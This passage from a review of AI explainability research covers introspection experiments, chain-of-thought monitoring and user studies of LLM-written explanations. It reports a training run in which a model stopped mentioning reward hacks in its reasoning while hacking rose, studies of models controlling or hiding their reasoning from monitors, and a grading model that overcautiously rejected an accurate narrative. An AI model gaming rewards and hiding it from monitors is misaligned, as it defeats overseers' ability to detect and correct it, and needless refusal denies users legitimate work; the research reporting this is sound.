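In another case from the same study, however, at least part of the model's explanation matched its computation. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model chose visual disturbances, explaining that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed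 those features, the model instead proposed asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

This way of looking inside a model is far from a general test. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and they chose their examples from the successes.

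### Can models report their own internal states?

In a 2026 paper on introspective awareness, Lindsey tested a version of Sarkar's no-access premise by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations the word produced and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought".

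At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Adding the patterns during unrelated questions did not increase the number of yes answers, so the patterns did not just make the model more likely to say yes.

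Most trials still failed, some in odd ways. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. The model may also have invented many details in its successful reports, such as how the "thought" felt.

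Singh and colleagues doubt that even the successes show a model monitoring itself. They added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without changing its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that the models detected something unusual, rather than a change to their internal state. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

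They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have needed access to those activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some of the internal evidence that Singh and colleagues had asked for. It identifies components that causally influence whether a model reports a disturbance and where in the text the model places it. This shows that a model's internal state can affect its report, but reporting a disturbance is much simpler than explaining why the model chose an answer.

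A model's account of itself can leave out information that is present in the model and affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, from late 2026, describes experiments in which researchers injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

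Experiments on learned preferences are closer to the question users ask. In a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly generated weights to the features of a choice, and the models could then report those weights accurately. This is like a bank's model correctly reporting how much a missed payment counts. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it, but that difference would probably matter little to a loan applicant.

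*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models can learn to report their learned preferences accurately even when the training never includes self-reports. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where they may be available to the computations that produce verbal reports, which fits the limit on access described earlier. Models that reported faithfully also used more similar computations for the decision and the report than other models did, so researchers might one day be able to recognise a faithful report without knowing the right answer. The evidence so far comes only from a restricted setting with specially trained models.

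Other comparisons found no sign that models have special access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched another model's probabilities. Across all these experiments, models' access to their own workings is patchy and often depends on special training.

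### How training changes what models write

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

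Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism probably does, because the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

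Models seem to differ in whether they can also hide their reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what their reasoning showed. OpenAI found this reassuring because a lack of control makes it harder for a model to mislead a monitor. By October, Cheng was pointing out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control, and that nobody had known this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

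By November, OpenAI had become more pessimistic about monitoring chains of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and some later training can increase control. Both measures are imperfect, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. If so, a chain of thought could be entirely accurate but omit most of the reasoning.

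Developers may be able to counter some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that preserves information about the output in the chain of thought. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, so it avoids the kind of pressure that caused problems at Google. It largely restored the usefulness of reasoning that other training had degraded, and on three benchmarks it helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been degraded. However, a chain of thought can give a monitor enough information to predict what the model will do while leaving out some of the reasons.

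## What happened when explanations were built into tools

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, Suh and colleagues gave cybersecurity analysts explanations computed from a model's actual behaviour, but the analysts still struggled to use them. The model, a neural network, predicted whether Python source files contained machine-learning code, to help analysts find parts of a program that might need extra testing. One screen from the tool lists a file called "uses_np_no_ml.py", a name suggesting that it uses numpy, a common mathematics library, but no machine learning. The model put the chance of machine learning at 87.4%, so an analyst would have had good reason to want an explanation.

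The team added SHAP and LIME, which highlighted words in the file that counted for or against the prediction. Some of the highlights were useful because they raised questions for analysts and developers to discuss. One user, for example, asked whether the model should rely on words such as "def" and "print", which appear in all kinds of Python programs.

The biggest problem was that SHAP and LIME sometimes contradicted each other. SHAP could highlight a word as strong support for the prediction while LIME highlighted the same word as strong evidence against it. The two methods probe the model differently and summarise the results with different formulas, and an analyst who sees opposite highlights cannot tell which to act on. The team had hoped that two methods would be more robust than one, but the disagreements confused people. These disagreements are also awkward for Sarkar, because he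 counts both methods as genuine explanations.

Analysts also confused the explanations with the model. After the team explained the difference, the analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. Checking highlighted words file by file took them too much effort. They wanted higher-level explanations that did not interrupt their work, and to understand how the model handled new files. Suh and colleagues write that explanations ought to answer questions such as when the model will fail and what its training data lacked, but highlighting a word like "print" does not answer either question.

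They thought an LLM might help by answering analysts' questions about the classifier, or by asking analysts how much risk they would accept and how much time they had. They also saw that the LLM might make something up if an analyst asked it to walk through the classifier's reasoning, which nobody knows.

These are early impressions from demonstrations of one tool to stakeholders and people similar to its intended users, without a formal evaluation. They show that such problems occur, but not how often, or whether a better display would have solved them. Users also welcomed any kind of explanation, and having one increased their confidence in AI, but that is good only if the confidence depends on what the explanation contains.

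### Turning attribution scores into prose

*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024), another paper from the workshop, uses the LLM more narrowly. SHAP still computes the explanation, and the LLM only rewrites the scores as readable prose, called a narrative. The LLM is describing another model, so a reader can check its text against the scores.

One of their prompts contains three scores from a model that predicts house prices:

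| Feature | This house | Average | Effect on predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-floor area | 854 sq ft | 583 sq ft | +$12,758 |
| Construction date | 2003 | 1976 | +$9,116 |
| Basement area | 856 sq ft | 1,074 sq ft | −$6,158 |

A correct narrative would be "The large second floor adds about $12,800 to the predicted price and the recent construction about $9,100, but the small basement takes off about $6,200." A subtly wrong one would be "The large second floor, recent construction and roomy basement add about $12,800, $9,100 and $6,200." The second version has the right dollar amounts, and it sounds natural because people like roomy basements, but it turns the basement's deduction into an increase. The three features together raised the prediction by about $15,700, whereas the wrong version implies about $28,000.

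Anyone with the table can catch this error. The fridge buyer has no such table, so researchers have to test self-explanations indirectly. However, the table can only show whether the prose matches SHAP. If SHAP gives a misleading picture of the model, a narrative that matches the table will be misleading too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reviews research in which charts of such scores often failed to improve people's decisions and sometimes made them worse.

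Zytek and colleagues proposed five measures for narratives. Four use a scale from 0 to 2:

- Soundness is correctness. Calling a rating of 5 out of 10 "high" would be misleading and score 1, and the missing minus sign would score 0.
- Completeness is how much of the original explanation the narrative includes.
- Fluency is how natural it sounds.
- Context-awareness is how far it "explains the explanation" with outside information.

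The fifth criterion is length. Context-awareness is the risky criterion because its top mark rewards claims that readers cannot check. A narrative earns 1 for a comparison with the average, which the table supports. To earn 2, it must suggest what may have caused a contribution, for instance that buyers want storage space, and SHAP scores can neither confirm nor refute that.

Zytek and colleagues tried five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was basic, and the others asked for a conversational tone, comparisons with the average, no numbers, or all the numbers. Each model wrote 90 narratives about predictions of house prices and student performance, which the researchers rated themselves. GPT-4 averaged 1.79 for soundness and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21. The researchers thought that high-stakes use would require a consistent 2. GPT-3.5 was slightly more fluent, and its texts were about half as long.

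They then showed 20 people recruited online six of the best-rated narratives and six bar charts of the same scores. Twelve preferred the narratives, four preferred the charts and the rest had no preference. On a five-point scale, the narratives averaged 4.55 for clarity and the charts 3.57. Participants also rated the narratives higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, at 3.86 to 3.09. But they made no decisions in the study, so it did not test whether they actually knew when to trust the algorithm. It also did not test whether they would have noticed a missing minus sign.

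Some evidence suggests that narratives improve understanding as well as satisfaction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people found narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. With narratives, people also did much better on objective tests of how the model reasoned, but they did not agree with its decisions more often.

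### Checking the prose automatically

Later in 2024, *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) automated the comparison with the scores. It uses GPT-4o for two components, a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that marks it. If the mark is too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead. The researchers dropped the "misleading" grade because people could not agree on what counted as misleading.

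An early version of the Grader regularly missed the error in the basement example, where the amounts are right but the direction is wrong. After the researchers added explicit instructions about direction, it agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 narratives and marked one of the 16 inaccurate ones as accurate. They had refined the instructions on those same 50 narratives, so the Grader would probably do worse on new ones.

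With a basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 4 out of 4 for both accuracy and completeness, but its narratives were long and stiff. Giving it five handwritten examples improved the style, but average accuracy fell to 3.1. The best overall result, with an accuracy of 3.8, came from giving it one handwritten example and three that the system had generated and the Grader had approved.

Some low marks were due to errors by the Grader. It gave one set of narratives about malicious PDF files zero for accuracy, probably because they described files as "larger" and it had no information about typical sizes. It also rejected a narrative about a poisonous mushroom, even though the narrative matched the scores. The researchers speculate that safety training had made the Grader overcautious. They had not yet tested whether the system helped people make decisions.

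In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), the narrator revises its text after feedback on faithfulness and coherence. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, instead gave an LLM examples of existing explanations and had it write both the technical explanation and the plain-language version for a new case. The LLM's rankings of the most important features correlated strongly (0.92) with those from standard methods, and a study with 56 people found the plain version clear and easy to use. But unless someone also runs a standard method on the new case, the reader again has no independent source to check the explanation against.

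*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on narratives used at work in a system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts had found SHAP charts slow to read, much as people at Lincoln Laboratory had. They said that narratives with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows" helped them decide sooner whether an alert needed a closer look, though faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

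### Personal preferences and privacy

Another workshop paper gives a reason to be careful with the explanations people like best. In *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI*, Li, Yang and Wang (2024) had six people play a game in which they repeatedly chose among three routes. All three routes took 15 minutes on average, and the players knew the AI's advice was no better than a random pick. Players who received the advice in their preferred format, such as text or a decision tree, followed it in seven of nine decisions. Those who received it in their least preferred format followed it in four of nine.

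Li and colleagues present the added trust as a benefit of personalisation, but it seems more like a warning because the advice was worthless. Each group had only three players, though, so the difference in trust may be due to chance.

Rithika Lakshminarayanan and Sanjana Gautam contributed *Balancing Act: Improving Privacy in AI through Explainability* to the same workshop. In *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) credit them with pointing out that explainability can make a system easier to manipulate. Freiberger's team applies this to its own tool, which uses GPT-4o to rate websites' privacy policies and explain the ratings. If companies learn what earns a good rating, they can reword a policy without treating anyone's data better. Lakshminarayanan and Gautam also inspired the team's suggestion that users should have to opt in before the tool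 personalises its explanations, because personalisation requires private information.

Twenty-two people tried the tool and found the explanations helpful, but some complained that the text for good and bad ratings was much the same, or that the chat did not fit the rating it was meant to justify. Freiberger and colleagues suggest fixed criteria and quotations from the policy. The quotations would let users check the evidence, although choosing between 3 and 4 out of 5 would still be partly subjective.

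### Whether explanations help people judge an answer

Four of the five Lincoln Laboratory authors returned to the workshop in 2025 with *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that smooth LLM narratives can hide a model's weaknesses and make people rely on it too much. It cites a study by He and colleagues in which 306 people worked on loan decisions. An LLM assistant that answered questions about the loan model was engaging and persuasive, and it led people to trust the model even when its predictions were wrong.

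Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. The groups accepted these shares of the answers:

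| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their figures also show a benefit from the chain of thought. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as with arguments for and against. The two-sided arguments led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters when mistakes are serious. This modestly supports Sarkar's untested proposal that models should argue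 both sides. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the chains of thought and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, without drawing on R1's process.

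Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from 2024. Sharma and colleagues found that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two separately. Sunnie Kim, who co-organised the 2024 workshop, found with colleagues in a 2025 study that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

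The effect also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to infer. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. An explanation, in words or as a heatmap, then left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

On logic questions from the US law school admission test, however, LLM explanations helped a great deal. In a study of 80 people, those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an LLM's explanation got 72.5% right. The AI was right 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations were not just copying its answers. When the AI was wrong, they still found the correct answer in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for people without an explanation. This may be because readers can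 check a verbal argument against the question step by step. But the two tasks also used different LLMs, which may explain some of the contrast.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) also reports that LLM explanations helped. When twenty volunteers answered questions about how far to trust someone or something, the explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. So LLM explanations can improve people's judgments, not only increase their trust.

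Suh and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that an LLM should act as a devil's advocate towards explanations of other models. For example, it could point out that SHAP and LIME disagree, or that a small change to the input would reverse the prediction. They offer prompts for this but have not tested them. They expect some resistance, because an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could therefore reject the ones that best reduce overreliance.
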